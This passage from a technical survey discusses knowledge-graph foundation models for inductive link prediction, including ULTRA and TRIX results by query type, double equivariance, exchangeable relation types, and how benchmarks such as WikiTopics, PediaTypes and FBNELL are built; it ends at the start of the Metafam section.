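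Pretraining the encoders raises the average only when the answer half is seen. It has almost no effect when only the query half is seen, and when neither half is seen, the random version scores slightly higher. Small samples can't fully explain that last result, because the random version scores higher on all four of GraIL's FB15k-237 datasets, which together have over 1,400 queries with neither half seen. On v1, for example, it scores 0.643 and the pretrained version scores 0.472.

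This may help explain why Pradel's briefly trained network comes close to ULTRA even on a wider set of 40 benchmarks (0.356 against 0.373).

### Why a seen query half can distract

If the query half of a test triple has been seen, the query already has known answers. For example, France is directly linked to Paris by "comprises", so the model tends to score Paris and entities in a similar position highly. According to Gregucci and colleagues, this improves predictions if the true answer resembles the known ones and worsens them otherwise.

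They tested the idea by counting how often at least one known answer scored at least as high as the true answer. This happened for 91.6% of query-only queries on WDsinger, 66.4% on DBpedia100k and 51.5% on WN18RR v4. On the first two graphs, ULTRA's MRR is far lower for query-only queries than overall, while on WN18RR v4 the difference is small (0.559 against 0.635).

The test is weaker evidence than it looks. The filtered rank ignores known answers, so they can lower the MRR only through wrong candidates that resemble them. The count also depends on the number of known answers. If a query has k known answers and the order is random, at least one of them ranks above the true answer with probability k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one known answer and 75% for three.

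A seen query half can also be useful. In the Mercedes example, the known fact that Hamilton drives for the team is one of the premises for inferring that his teammate Russell does too. On three of GraIL's four WN18RR datasets, ULTRA does better on queries where only the query half is seen than on those where neither half is. On v1, its MRR is 0.643 when only the query half is seen and 0.352 when neither is.

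The asymmetry between the halves also appears in models that don't pass messages. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* found a similar pattern in embedding models in 2020. When many people are known to be US citizens, it is easier to predict that Barack Obama's nationality is American. But when many people are known to have been born in Chicago, it is harder to name Michelle Obama as one of them, even with the other known answers filtered out. The paper suggests that the model has to fit too many answers to one question. The pattern was strongest on the Freebase datasets and much less evident on WN18RR. Gregucci and colleagues also ran Flock, a model based on random walks, on one thinned version of FB15k-237. Its MRR was 0.476 on answer-only queries and 0.018 on query-only ones, so the way ULTRA passes messages may be only part of the explanation.

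### Popularity and the number of answers

Popular entities are more likely to have a seen answer half, and models are often biased toward them anyway. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) describes a biomedical study in which embedding models were biased toward well-connected genes for all 137 diseases tested. Gregucci and colleagues therefore compared answers with similar numbers of known triples on the 17 new-entity graphs. For answers with 34 to 55 known triples, ULTRA's MRR was 0.511 on answer-only queries and 0.133 on query-only ones. A gap remained in every range they report, but they left out the least connected entities because scores for those were close to zero.

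They also separated relation types by how many heads and tails each usually has:

| Relation type | Query only | Answer only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.494 | 0.692 | 0.198 |
| One-to-many | 0.061 | 0.431 | 0.370 |
| Many-to-one | 0.206 | 0.540 | 0.334 |
| Many-to-many | 0.307 | 0.659 | 0.352 |
| All | 0.140 | 0.572 | 0.432 |

The number of answers seems to account for some of the asymmetry, because the gap within each type is smaller than the overall gap. Gregucci and colleagues, however, conclude that the number of answers does not account for it.

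### When neither half is seen

Without a half-link, a model depends more on the relation graph and on longer paths. Gregucci and colleagues checked whether adding a test triple to the inference graph would create a new edge in the relation graph. On four benchmarks, this happened in ULTRA's relation graph for at most 9.2% of all queries. If the edge already exists, the relation graph contains the general pattern even though the inference graph contains neither half of the triple.

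TRIX's relation graph records which entity produces each edge, so a test triple with an unseen half nearly always adds a new edge. A version of TRIX that runs its relation and entity networks only once has an MRR of 0.188 on these queries, while the full model, which alternates between the two, reaches 0.268. A more detailed relation graph therefore does not by itself help the model apply a pattern to new entities.

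Some test answers have no known triples. Pradel found five such entities in FBNELL, a fully inductive benchmark. A model that ignores names can't tell them apart, so it must give them identical scores. When these entities were the correct answers, ULTRA ranked them between 12th and 530th.

### Fine-tuning changes the ranking

Gregucci and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the training graphs of 22 fully inductive benchmarks and tested it on the same inference graphs as before. The table gives the average MRR before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned averages for all queries come from the per-graph results.

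| Model | All queries | Both seen | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA | 0.346 → 0.373 | 0.385 → 0.399 | 0.562 → 0.580 | 0.103 → 0.149 | 0.214 → 0.250 |
| MOTIF | 0.349 → 0.376 | 0.372 → 0.396 | 0.545 → 0.583 | 0.142 → 0.157 | 0.229 → 0.235 |
| TRIX | 0.368 → 0.366 | 0.370 → 0.394 | 0.579 → 0.597 | 0.166 → 0.115 | 0.235 → 0.189 |

TRIX falls from first to last place on queries whose answer half is unseen. Its overall MRR barely changes, because gains on the other queries offset the losses. TRIX can normally fall back on its zero-shot weights, but Gregucci and colleagues switched that option off for this comparison.

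They take ULTRA's and MOTIF's gains from fine-tuning as a sign that the inference graph contains evidence that the pretrained weights don't use. They argue that nothing else can carry over from the training graph, because it shares no entities or relation types with the inference graph. In their data, however, InGram's mixed datasets share some relation types, and NL-0 has no new ones. More importantly, the two graphs in most of these benchmarks come from the same source, so fine-tuning can adapt the weights to that source's typical structure even when the entities and relation types differ.

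### Half-links and leakage

A half-link seen in the inference graph is legitimate evidence, because that graph contains the facts a user would have. Someone filling in a missing nationality, for example, should consider which countries are common answers. The leak in FB15k was different because the training graph often contained the test fact itself in reverse.

A high score on answer-only queries does not show how the model found the answers. The model could be using little more than frequency, like the popularity rule in the previous section, which can only predict answers whose answer half is seen. It could also be combining the half-link with a longer path.

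The four cases also don't measure how far the test graph is from the training data, because they depend only on the test triple and the inference graph. Hetionet covers biomedicine, which is far from ULTRA's general-purpose training graphs, yet both halves are seen in nearly all its test triples. ULTRA's MRR on Hetionet is only 0.250. WN18RR v3 comes from the same source as one of ULTRA's training graphs, but neither half is seen in 17.8% of its test triples, one of the highest shares in the suite.

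## Why new names do not make a new distribution

The number of new relation types in a test graph does not measure its distance from the training data either. A test graph can have entirely new names and still be identical to the training graph for a model that ignores names. Zhou and colleagues formalize this by treating a change of names as a permutation.

### Renaming as a permutation

Number the entities of a graph from 1 to N and its relation types from 1 to R. The graph then becomes a table A with N × R × N cells, where A[i, k, j] is 1 if the triple (i, k, j) is a known fact and 0 otherwise. A renaming consists of a permutation φ of the entity numbers and a permutation τ of the relation numbers. It moves each entry to the cell with the new numbers:

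(φ ∘ τ ∘ A)[φ(i), τ(k), φ(j)] = A[i, k, j]

The small racing and company graphs from the first section show how this works. Here the racing graph's numbers follow the order of appearance, and the company graph's numbers are alphabetical:

| | Racing graph | Numbers | Company graph | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Max Verstappen) | (1, 1, 2) | (Google, employee, Sanjay Ghemawat) | (1, 3, 3) |
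| Known | (Max Verstappen, teammate, Sergio Pérez) | (2, 2, 3) | (Sanjay Ghemawat, colleague, Jeff Dean) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Known | (Red Bull Racing, team principal, Christian Horner) | (1, 3, 4) | (Google, chief executive, Sundar Pichai) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Missing | (Red Bull Racing, racing driver, Sergio Pérez) | (1, 1, 3) | (Google, employee, Jeff Dean) | (1, 3, 2) |

Swapping entities 2 and 3 and relation types 1 and 3 turns the known facts of the racing graph into those of the company graph, so the two graphs are isomorphic. The same swaps turn (1, 1, 3) into (1, 3, 2), so the two missing facts are isomorphic triples. The triple (Google, employee, Sundar Pichai) is not isomorphic to the missing racing fact, because no renaming that turns the racing graph into the company graph maps Pérez to Pichai.

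### Double equivariance

Let s(A) be the table of scores that a model gives to all possible triples of graph A. The model is doubly equivariant if, for all φ and τ,

s(φ ∘ τ ∘ A) = φ ∘ τ ∘ s(A)

Renaming the entities and relation types in the input only renames them in the output. The score in cell (1, 1, 3) of the racing graph must therefore equal the score in cell (1, 3, 2) of the company graph, whatever the model's weights are.

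The racing graph has 4! × 3! = 144 different numberings. A doubly equivariant model would give the true answer the same rank under every numbering, so a benchmark made of all 144 would look varied but repeat the same test.

NBFNet has this property only for entities. ULTRA also has it for relation types because of its relation graph, and Pradel achieves this by turning relation types into unnamed nodes. Zhou and colleagues' ISDEA+ runs one graph neural network on the triples of a given relation type and a second on the triples of all other types combined, so the order of the types makes no difference.

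InGram is a partial exception. Its scores change from run to run, but their average over many runs is doubly equivariant. Zhou and colleagues' DEq-InGram therefore averages InGram's scores over several random initializations, without retraining it.

### Rules without names

A logical rule usually names its relation types. "If X has racing driver Y, and Y has teammate Z, then X has racing driver Z" is useless on the company graph. Zhou and colleagues extend such rules by replacing the names with variables, which gives a rule like this:

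(E₁, C₁, E₃) and (E₃, C₂, E₂) ⇒ (E₁, C₁, E₂)

A rule of this kind applies to all distinct entities E₁, E₂, E₃ and all distinct relation types C₁, C₂. For every such rule, there is provably a function that also does not depend on names and accepts exactly the triples the rule implies.

With C₁ = employee and C₂ = colleague, the rule gives the missing fact about the company. But it also applies to every other pair of relation types. From (Mercedes, racing driver, Lewis Hamilton) and (Lewis Hamilton, residence, Monaco), it produces (Mercedes, racing driver, Monaco), which is false.

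A better rule adds premises that require an example of the same pattern elsewhere in the graph: (E₄, C₁, E₅), (E₅, C₂, E₆) and (E₄, C₁, E₆). The rule applies to "racing driver" and "teammate" if another team has two teammates who both drive for it, but not to "racing driver" and "residence", because no team has a city as its driver. Zhou and colleagues allow such disconnected premises. In their example, a model that has learned to copy a chain of family relations for uncles can do the same for aunts, a relation type that is new at test time. A model without names therefore depends on the inference graph for evidence of how each relation type behaves.

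### New vocabulary and structural shift

Real test graphs are never exact renamed copies of the training graph, but a similar argument applies to distributions. Suppose the test graph is a fresh draw from the process that generated the training graph, with all its names replaced. A doubly equivariant model then has the same expected MRR on the test graph as it would have with the old names, and the test is in-distribution.

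The synthetic benchmark Metafam comes close to this case. *A Multi-Task Perspective for Link Prediction with New Relation Types and Nodes* (Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro, 2023) builds the test graph from new family trees and permutes the 29 relation types of the training trees. The renaming does not make the test harder for a doubly equivariant model, but the test is still useful because the training data contain conflicting patterns.

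The distribution can also change while the names stay the same. *Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) introduces GraphLog, a benchmark of 57 artificial "worlds" that draw on the same 20 relation types. Each world has 20 rules from a common pool of 76, and each rule derives one relation type from a chain of two others. Worlds that share more rules are more similar, so varying the number of shared rules allows both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

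| | Same distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old relation types | Random split of one graph | Two GraphLog worlds with few rules in common |
| New relation types | Racing graph and company graph | Racing graph and a taxonomy of living things |

Counting shared rules works as a measure of the difference between two worlds for models that store a vector for each relation type. It can exaggerate the difference for a doubly equivariant model, because two worlds could have no rule in common and still be identical up to renaming. For example, a rule that derives type 3 from types 1 and 2 has the same form as one that derives type 6 from types 4 and 5.

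### Exchangeable relation types

Double equivariance treats all relation types as interchangeable until the graph shows a difference between them. Whether that is reasonable depends on the data. Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro describe the graph as a random draw from a distribution P. Two relation types r and r′ are exchangeable if there are an entity permutation π and a relation permutation σ such that

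σ(r) = r′ and P(A) = P(σ ∘ π ∘ A) for every graph A

For example, suppose that a firm can supply another firm, lend to it, or both. Two processes generate these links with the following probabilities:

| Links from the first firm to the second | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Supplies only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lends to only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In process 1, swapping "supplies" and "lends to" leaves every probability the same, so the two relation types are exchangeable. In process 2 they are not exchangeable, because supplying without lending is twice as likely as lending without supplying.

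Exchangeability divides the relation types into separate classes. This follows from three properties:

1. Every relation type is exchangeable with itself, because a permutation that changes nothing leaves P the same.
2. If a pair of permutations takes r to r′ without changing P, the inverse permutations take r′ back to r without changing P.
3. If one pair takes r₁ to r₂ and another takes r₂ to r₃, doing both in turn takes r₁ to r₃, again without changing P.

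Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro call each class a relational task. Members of a class necessarily follow the same predictive patterns, but the reverse isn't true. A Formula One team has two drivers and a company may have thousands of employees, so under the strict definition "racing driver" and "employee" would belong to different classes even if the teammate rule held for both. That definition would probably put nearly every relation type in a real graph in a class of its own. The paper's examples use the idea more loosely, for relation types that share a predictive pattern.

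### Racing teammates and gymnastics teammates

One of these examples is a training graph that covers both racing and gymnastics:

| | Racing | Gymnastics |
|---|---|---|
| Known | (Horner, team principal of, Verstappen) | (Landi, coach of, Biles) |
| Known | (Verstappen, teammate of, Pérez) | (Biles, teammate of, Lee) |
| Candidate | (Horner, team principal of, Pérez) | (Landi, coach of, Lee) |
| Does it follow? | Yes | No |

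Racing teammates have the same team principal, but gymnasts on the same team may have different coaches, so "team principal of" and "coach of" are not exchangeable. In a test graph about a business, "boss of" behaves like "team principal of" because members of a team have the same boss.

If nothing else in the graph distinguishes the two sports, the two candidates are isomorphic, and a doubly equivariant model must give both the same score s. Suppose that a share p of such cases in the training data come from racing, and for simplicity that the conclusion is always false in gymnastics. Training on the usual log loss minimizes

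−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

which has its minimum at s = p. With p = 0.7, the model gives 0.7 to both Pérez and Lee. It also gives 0.7 to the equivalent candidate in the business graph, where a model trained only on racing would give nearly 1. The gymnastics data have made the prediction worse, which is an example of negative transfer. The MRR falls only if the lower score lets a wrong candidate move ahead.

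In a second example, two chains are identical once the names of people and relations are removed, but the answer repeats a different relation type in each. If Alice is a parent of Bob and Bob is a sibling of Cole, then Alice is a parent of Cole, so the answer is the first relation type in the chain. If Dina is a sibling of Elmo and Elmo is a child of Faye, then Dina is a child of Faye, so the answer is the second.

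This conflict depends on which facts the graph records. "Sibling of" is symmetric, so the graph could also include reverse triples such as (Cole, sibling of, Bob). A model could then tell the chains apart and learn to repeat whichever relation type is not symmetric.

Other evidence in the inference graph can help in a similar way. MTDEA, a model by Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro, learns to sort relation types into a few classes and gives each class its own vector, so that it can treat the classes differently. At test time it uses the known facts to assign the new relation types to classes, while all its other weights stay fixed. This is a mild form of training on the new graph. *KGPFN* (2026) likewise argues that transferable structural patterns may not capture how a relation type works in a particular graph. Its model reads positive and negative examples of the queried relation type at test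 time.

### When the model is the limit

Some failures that look like conflicting patterns come from the model's design. Kim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Flock*, object that current models must give "like" and "dislike" the same vector if they have the same structural role. Suppose the query is for a friend of Ann. One candidate is connected to Ann by the path "like, like" and another by "like, dislike". A model with one vector for both relation types can't distinguish these paths.

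But no renaming turns the first path into the second, because only the first repeats a relation type. Double equivariance would therefore allow different scores. The problem arises because ULTRA and similar models compute a vector for each relation type before they score entities.

Kim and colleagues built 220 small artificial graphs, called Petals, to test for this weakness. In each graph, the model has to choose between two candidates at the same distance. The candidates are not isomorphic, but a model that gives two relation types the same vector cannot tell them apart. ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and Flock was right every time. The models had trained on these same graphs, so the test measures what they can represent, not how well they generalize.

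Flock avoids the weakness by taking random walks through the graph and numbering the entities and relation types in the order each walk encounters them. Its scores vary from run to run, but isomorphic triples get the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average. Randomness can't resolve the conflict between Pérez and Lee if their triples are isomorphic.

### What a demanding benchmark needs

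Reserving relation types at random, as InGram's procedure does, rarely removes a pattern from training. Suppose m relation types follow the same pattern, and the builder reserves a share p of all relation types for the test graph. A reserved type has no counterpart among the unreserved types only if the other m − 1 are also reserved, which has a probability of about p^(m−1). With p = 0.4, as for FB-75, the probability is 40% for a pair, 16% for a group of three and under 3% for a group of five.

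A demanding test needs a graph whose structure and predictive patterns differ from those of the training graph, but not completely. If no training pattern holds in the test graph, the model has learned nothing it can use there. If the patterns are reversed, a model that learned them well will do worse than one that learned nothing. Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro therefore require the test graph to show patterns found in training. In their formal setting, the classes of relation types at test time are a subset of those in the training graph. The model must then work out which of several learned patterns applies, so a fair test has to include enough known facts for it to do so.

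In real graphs, no one has a complete list of the patterns. Combining two sources does not guarantee that their patterns differ. FBNELL combines facts from Freebase and NELL, but its creators say that the relation types from both may still belong to a single class. A low score doesn't prove that the patterns conflict, either. The test graph could also be sparse or have many more candidates, or the model may never have learned the relevant pattern.

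### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhou and colleagues conclude that double equivariance is necessary but not sufficient for learning across knowledge graphs from different domains. It guarantees that a model treats renamed copies of a graph alike, but does not guarantee that the model has learned anything that holds in a different graph. For example, a model that gives every triple the same score is doubly equivariant, and so is the Personalized PageRank baseline, which discards relation types.

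The condition is necessary when the model has only the graph's structure. InGram and Flock satisfy it only on average. A model that reads relation names or descriptions, such as RAILD, can also transfer without satisfying it, because the texts "coach of" and "team principal of" differ even when their triples are isomorphic.

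## How benchmarks with separate training and test domains are built

There are two ways to get a test graph from another domain. One is to divide a large graph by subject, so that a model might train on sport and then complete a graph about health. The other is to train on one database and test on another. Both are meant to move whole groups of related relation types into the test graph together, which InGram's random selection rarely does.

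### WikiTopics: one graph divided by subject

Zhou and colleagues built WikiTopics from Wikidata5M, a large part of Wikidata in which every entity has a Wikipedia page. It has 822 relation types, such as "director of" and "designed by". The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the relation types into 11 topics according to their textual descriptions.
2. For each topic, take all the triples that have one of its relation types.
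3. Sample 10,000 entities from this subgraph with a method called Forest Fire, and keep the triples between them.
4. Draw a batch of random triples to hold out, but leave out any triple with an entity that would no longer occur in the rest of the graph. Repeat until 10% of the triples are held out.

The descriptions are used only for sorting. The models receive neither names nor descriptions, only the structure of the graph.

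Because of step 4, an entity with only one triple cannot appear in a test triple. Test triples therefore tend to involve the better-connected entities in each graph, and the answer to every query appears in at least one triple of the inference graph.

Step 1 depends on judgement, because many relation types fit more than one topic. "Place of birth", for example, could belong to people or to locations. WikiTopics has two versions, and their groupings differ considerably. The sampled test graphs for health and taxonomy have 7 and 9 relation types in the first version, and 20 and 31 in the second, which the rest of this description uses.

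### Forest Fire sampling

Forest Fire, which Jure Leskovec and Christos Faloutsos tested as a sampling method in 2006, imitates a fire that spreads from tree to tree:

1. Choose a random entity and "burn" it, which means adding it to the sample.
2. Draw a random number x that is k with probability (1 − p)pᵏ, where p is the burning probability.
3. Burn x of the entity's neighbours, chosen at random from those not yet burned. If there are fewer than x, burn them all.
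4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each newly burned entity.
5. If the fire dies out before the sample is large enough, start a new one.

The mean of x is p / (1 − p). Zhou and colleagues set p to 0.8, which gives a mean of 4 and a 20% chance that the fire goes no further from a given entity. These numbers apply to the original method, but software packages can define the burning probability differently, so the fires used to build WikiTopics may have spread faster or more slowly.

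Suppose a fire starts at Lewis Hamilton, where x is 2, and spreads to Mercedes and Monaco. If x is 1 for Mercedes, the fire continues from there to one other entity, perhaps George Russell. If x is 0 for Monaco, the fire stops there, however many residents Monaco has in the graph. GraIL's procedure would instead have taken all of Monaco's neighbours, up to the cap.

### How the eleven topics differ

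The table gives the size of each sampled graph. The average degree is the average number of triples per entity, with held-out triples included.

| Topic | Relation types | Known triples | Held-out triples | Average degree | Triples per relation type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and media | 45 | 28,023 | 3,113 | 6.23 | 692 |
| Awards | 10 | 25,056 | 2,783 | 5.57 | 2,784 |
| Education | 15 | 14,193 | 1,575 | 3.15 | 1,051 |
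| Health and genetics | 20 | 15,337 | 1,703 | 3.41 | 852 |
| Infrastructure | 27 | 21,646 | 2,405 | 4.81 | 891 |
| Location | 35 | 80,269 | 8,918 | 17.84 | 2,548 |
| Organization | 18 | 30,214 | 3,357 | 6.71 | 1,865 |
| People | 25 | 58,530 | 6,503 | 13.01 | 2,601 |
| Science and language | 42 | 12,516 | 1,388 | 2.78 | 331 |
| Sport | 20 | 46,717 | 5,190 | 10.38 | 2,595 |
| Taxonomy and biology | 31 | 19,416 | 2,157 | 4.32 | 696 |

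The topics differ much more in structure than two random samples of one graph would. Location has more than six times the average degree of Science. Science has 13,904 triples, which is not very far above the 9,999 in a tree with 10,000 entities. Removing a triple from a tree leaves no path between its two entities, so a model that follows paths will often have few paths to use in Science, but it will usually have many in Location.

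The domains also differ in how many triples they have per relation type. Awards has ten relation types, with nearly 2,800 triples each on average, while Science has 42, with about 330 each. A model trained on Awards therefore gets many examples of a few relation types and may be tested on a domain with far more.

Every topic has 10,000 entities, so rankings over all entities always have the same number of candidates. This removes one source of variation, since the number of candidates differs widely across GraIL's datasets.

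The number of relation types affects relation prediction, in which the query is (head, ?, tail). Zhou and colleagues rank the true relation type against 50 random wrong ones, drawn with replacement because some graphs have fewer than 50. Awards has only nine wrong types, so each appears about 5.6 times on average. If the model scores one wrong type above the true one, the true type drops to about rank 7. If it scores two above, the true type drops to about rank 12. Hits@10 in Awards is therefore roughly the share of queries for which the model ranks the true type in the top two of the ten types.

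The table's relation types add up to 288, about a third of the 822 in Wikidata5M. Most of the others were presumably too rare to appear in the sample. Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro list more relation types than the table does for Art (65) and Location (62), but the same numbers of triples. Their higher counts probably include relation types that belong to the topic but have no triples in the sample.

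### What the topics still share

No two topics share a relation type, because step 1 puts each relation type into only one group. The procedure doesn't separate entities, so Lewis Hamilton could be in the Sport graph through his team and in the People graph through his parents. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many entities the topics share. Their definition of the task requires only that the inference graph contain some entities and some relation types that are not in the training graphs, so it allows this overlap.

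The overlap could be small. If each topic drew its 10,000 entities uniformly at random from the roughly 4.6 million in Wikidata5M, two topics would share about 10,000 × 10,000 / 4,600,000 ≈ 22. The real number is probably higher, because each topic covers only part of the entities and a fire is more likely to reach well-connected ones, such as large countries.

Shared entities don't help a model like ULTRA, which stores nothing about individual entities. They matter for models that store entity vectors or read entity descriptions, and for anyone using WikiTopics as a strict test with new entities.

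All eleven graphs also share Wikidata's conventions. For example, it records some relations in both directions, such as "parent" and "child". Grouping by description will tend to put both directions in the same topic, and Zhou and colleagues do not describe removing such pairs. A model could therefore learn to reverse triples in one topic and do the same in another, which is the shortcut that Toutanova and Chen removed from FB15k.

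Dividing a graph by relation type also makes the task less realistic. A sports database might well record where its athletes were born, but if the birthplace relation belongs to another topic, the Sport graph doesn't contain it, even when it would help predict which national team someone plays for.

### PediaTypes: paired graphs from different databases

Zhou and colleagues built a second benchmark, PediaTypes, from four pairs of graphs in OpenEA, a library of datasets for entity alignment. Entity alignment is the task of finding which entities in two graphs are the same thing. Either graph in a pair can be the training graph, so the four pairs give eight tests.

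| Pair | Tests | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| English and French DBpedia | EN-FR, FR-EN | language edition |
| English and German DBpedia | EN-DE, DE-EN | language edition |
| DBpedia and Wikidata | DB-WD, WD-DB | database |
| DBpedia and YAGO | DB-YG, YG-DB | database |

DBpedia consists of facts extracted from Wikipedia. YAGO combines facts from Wikipedia, WordNet and the geographical database GeoNames.

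The OpenEA graphs are too large for some models, so the builders reduced each one separately by breadth-first sampling, which explores the entities closest to the starting point first:

1. Put the entity with the most triples into a queue.
2. Take the first entity from the queue and collect its triples. If there are more than a fixed maximum, keep a random selection.
3. Add these triples to the sample, and put the entities at their other ends at the back of the queue.
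4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, but stop expanding entities once the sample reaches its size limit.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as GraIL's sampling algorithm, although the algorithm in the GraIL paper starts from random roots. They then split each graph's triples 80:10:10 into training, validation and test sets. For EN-FR, the model is trained and tuned on the English graph and scored on the French graph's test triples.

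OpenEA's graph pairs were chosen because their content overlaps, which suits entity alignment but limits how much can change between training and test. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two web addresses, one from English DBpedia and one from French DBpedia, that refer to the same thing. Starting each sample from the best-connected entity may increase the overlap. If that entity is the same country in both graphs, both samples expand from that country.

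The relation types overlap as well. The language editions of DBpedia mostly use English relation names, so a relation type such as "award" can occur under the same name in both editions of a pair. Zhou and colleagues treat the two occurrences as different relation types and don't tell the models that they match, so the relation types in the language pairs are new only because of this choice. If the names were kept, the same data could reasonably test a model like NBFNet, which needs relation types it saw in training.

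The two schemas in the DBpedia–YAGO pair probably have less in common. DBpedia100k, a benchmark made from DBpedia, has 470 relation types, while YAGO3-10, made from YAGO, has 37. A relation type in YAGO may correspond to several in DBpedia or to none, and patterns that depend on the finer distinctions can't carry over. This pair is also the hardest for ULTRA. But both graphs still describe similar things and take many of their facts from Wikipedia.

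The two graphs in each PediaTypes pair differ more in their data source than in their subject. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test whether a model that ignores names can learn from one graph and do well on the other, so the two graphs should have similar patterns. A high score on EN-FR shows that a model can cope with new names and moderate differences between databases, but it is little evidence that the model would do well in a new field.

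### WikiTopics-MT: two topics in one training graph

WikiTopics also became the basis for a benchmark about conflicting patterns. Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro wanted training graphs in which different relation types follow different patterns, and test graphs for which at least one of those patterns is useful. ("MT" stands for multi-task.) They used a model called ISDEA, the predecessor of ISDEA+, to find suitable combinations:

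1. Train ISDEA on each of the 11 topics and test it on all 11. This gives 121 scores for each version of WikiTopics.
2. Choose two topics with poor transfer between them, such as Health and Sport.
3. Combine the two topics into one training graph.
4. Choose test topics on which ISDEA does well after training on one of the two topics, but not necessarily after training on the other.

The scores in step 1 are MRRs from ranking each true triple in a single list with 24 triples that have a wrong tail and 26 that have a wrong relation type. To save memory and time, the builders ran ISDEA without one of its usual inputs, the shortest distance between the two entities.

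The procedure led to four training graphs with two test topics each. The numbers in brackets are average degrees.

| Scenario | WikiTopics version | Training topics | Relation types in training | Test topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | first | Art and People (7.1) | 35 | Health (3.1), Taxonomy (3.7) |
| MT2 | first | Sport and Health (9.7) | 19 | Location (5.1), Science (3.3) |
| MT3 | second | People and Taxonomy (12.8) | 99 | Art (6.2), Infrastructure (4.8) |
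| MT4 | second | Location and Organization (12.0) | 94 | Health (3.4), Science (2.8) |

For MT4, the paper's text gives the topics shown here, but its table of statistics lists People and Taxonomy as the training topics and Location and Organization as the test topics. The text is more likely to be right, because the paper counts 62 relation types for Location and 34 for Organization, and the total of 96 is close to the 94 in MT4's training graph. People and Taxonomy account for the 99 relation types in MT3.

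Each combined graph again has 10,000 entities. The MT3 graph has about 64,000 triples, while the separate People and Taxonomy graphs have about 87,000 in total. The builders must therefore have drawn a new sample or reduced the combined graph, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

### Choosing topics by a model's failures

Using a model's results to build a benchmark can be circular. Zhou, Bevilacqua and Ribeiro developed MTDEA to improve on ISDEA, which they use as a baseline. They chose the datasets for this comparison partly because ISDEA transfers poorly between the training topics, so a win for MTDEA on them doesn't show how often it would win on topics chosen at random.

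They use this method because no one can directly observe which relation types follow the same patterns. ISDEA treats all relation types as exchangeable, so they take poor transfer between two topics as a sign that the topics' relation types are not exchangeable with each other. They conclude only that the combined graphs are likely to contain several tasks.

Poor transfer can have other causes, though. Any model may do badly on a graph as sparse as Science, whatever it trained on. Step 2 doesn't rule this out, because it uses the score for a pair of topics and doesn't measure how hard the test topic is in general. Step 4 is better here, because if a model does well on a topic after training on Art and badly after training on People, the test graph can't be the whole problem. Even then, People might have fewer useful patterns than Art, without having any that conflict.

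Density is another possible explanation. In all four scenarios, the training graph has about two to four times the average degree of the test graphs. A model could lose accuracy because it was trained on entities with more triples around them, even if all the patterns were the same.

The circularity is limited because the builders chose the topics using ISDEA's results after training on single topics, not its scores on the combined graphs. The bias should also be smaller when comparing models not used in the selection, such as ULTRA and TRIX, although these may share some of ISDEA's weaknesses because all three ignore names. A cleaner design would measure the difference between topics without a model, as GraphLog does by counting shared rules, but this requires knowing the rules that generated the data.

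### A different WikiTopics-MT in the 57-graph suite

WikiTopics-MT accounts for eight of the 23 fully inductive graphs in the suite of 57 on which researchers compare knowledge-graph foundation models. FBNELL and Metafam, described below, account for two more. The training graphs in the suite don't seem to be the two-topic combinations from the original paper. *KGPFN* gives these sizes, without held-out triples:

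| Test graph | Relation types, training | Relation types, test | Triples, training | Triples, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 Taxonomy | 10 | 9 | 17,178 | 16,526 |
| MT1 Health | 7 | 7 | 14,371 | 14,110 |
| MT2 Organization | 10 | 11 | 23,233 | 21,976 |
| MT2 Science | 16 | 16 | 16,471 | 14,852 |
| MT3 Art | 45 | 45 | 27,262 | 28,023 |
| MT3 Infrastructure | 24 | 27 | 21,990 | 21,646 |
| MT4 Science | 42 | 42 | 12,576 | 12,516 |
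| MT4 Health | 21 | 20 | 15,539 | 15,337 |

In the original design, both MT1 tests use the same training graph, with 35 relation types and 32,145 known triples. In the suite, each test has its own training graph, and this graph is nearly the same size as the test graph in every row. The likeliest explanation is that both are samples of the same topic. (The suite also has Organization as a test topic in MT2, where the original paper has Location.)

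If this is right, the training and test graphs probably share most of their relation types, and the label "fully inductive" doesn't fit these eight pairs. Zero-shot tests are unaffected, because a model such as ULTRA isn't trained on the suite's training graphs before the test. But a model fine-tuned on one of those graphs is trained on the same domain as the test. This would help explain the gains from fine-tuning that Gregucci and colleagues found for ULTRA and MOTIF.

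### FBNELL: two sources on both sides

FBNELL, from the same paper as WikiTopics-MT, combines FB15k-237 and NELL-995:

1. For the training graph, take the 50 most frequent relation types of each dataset and extract their triples.
2. For the test graph, do the same with the 100 most frequent relation types of each.
3. Use only triples with new relation types as test triples. The remaining triples form the inference graph.

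The training graph has 100 relation types and 10,275 known triples. The test graph has 10,685 known triples and 597 test triples. The paper reports 200 relation types in the test graph, while *KGPFN* reports 183.

These steps can't be the whole procedure. FB15k-237 has about 310,000 triples and 237 relation types, so its 50 most frequent types must have at least 50/237 of the triples, or about 65,000. The finished training graph, with triples from both datasets, has fewer than 12,000. The builders must have sampled the triples, but they don't say how, and they don't mention a step that keeps the entities of the two graphs apart.

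FBNELL's training and test graphs both contain Freebase and NELL data, so it doesn't test transfer from Freebase to NELL, as its name might suggest. The graphs also have nearly the same average degree, 4.79 in training and 4.78 at test time. But the test triples have less frequent relation types, which the model must predict in a graph that still contains frequent, familiar ones. This makes FBNELL closer to InGram's mixed datasets than to WikiTopics.

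### Metafam: a conflict by design

In the synthetic benchmark Metafam, the builders knew the conflicting patterns in advance. They generated family trees with existing software for reasoning about family relations:

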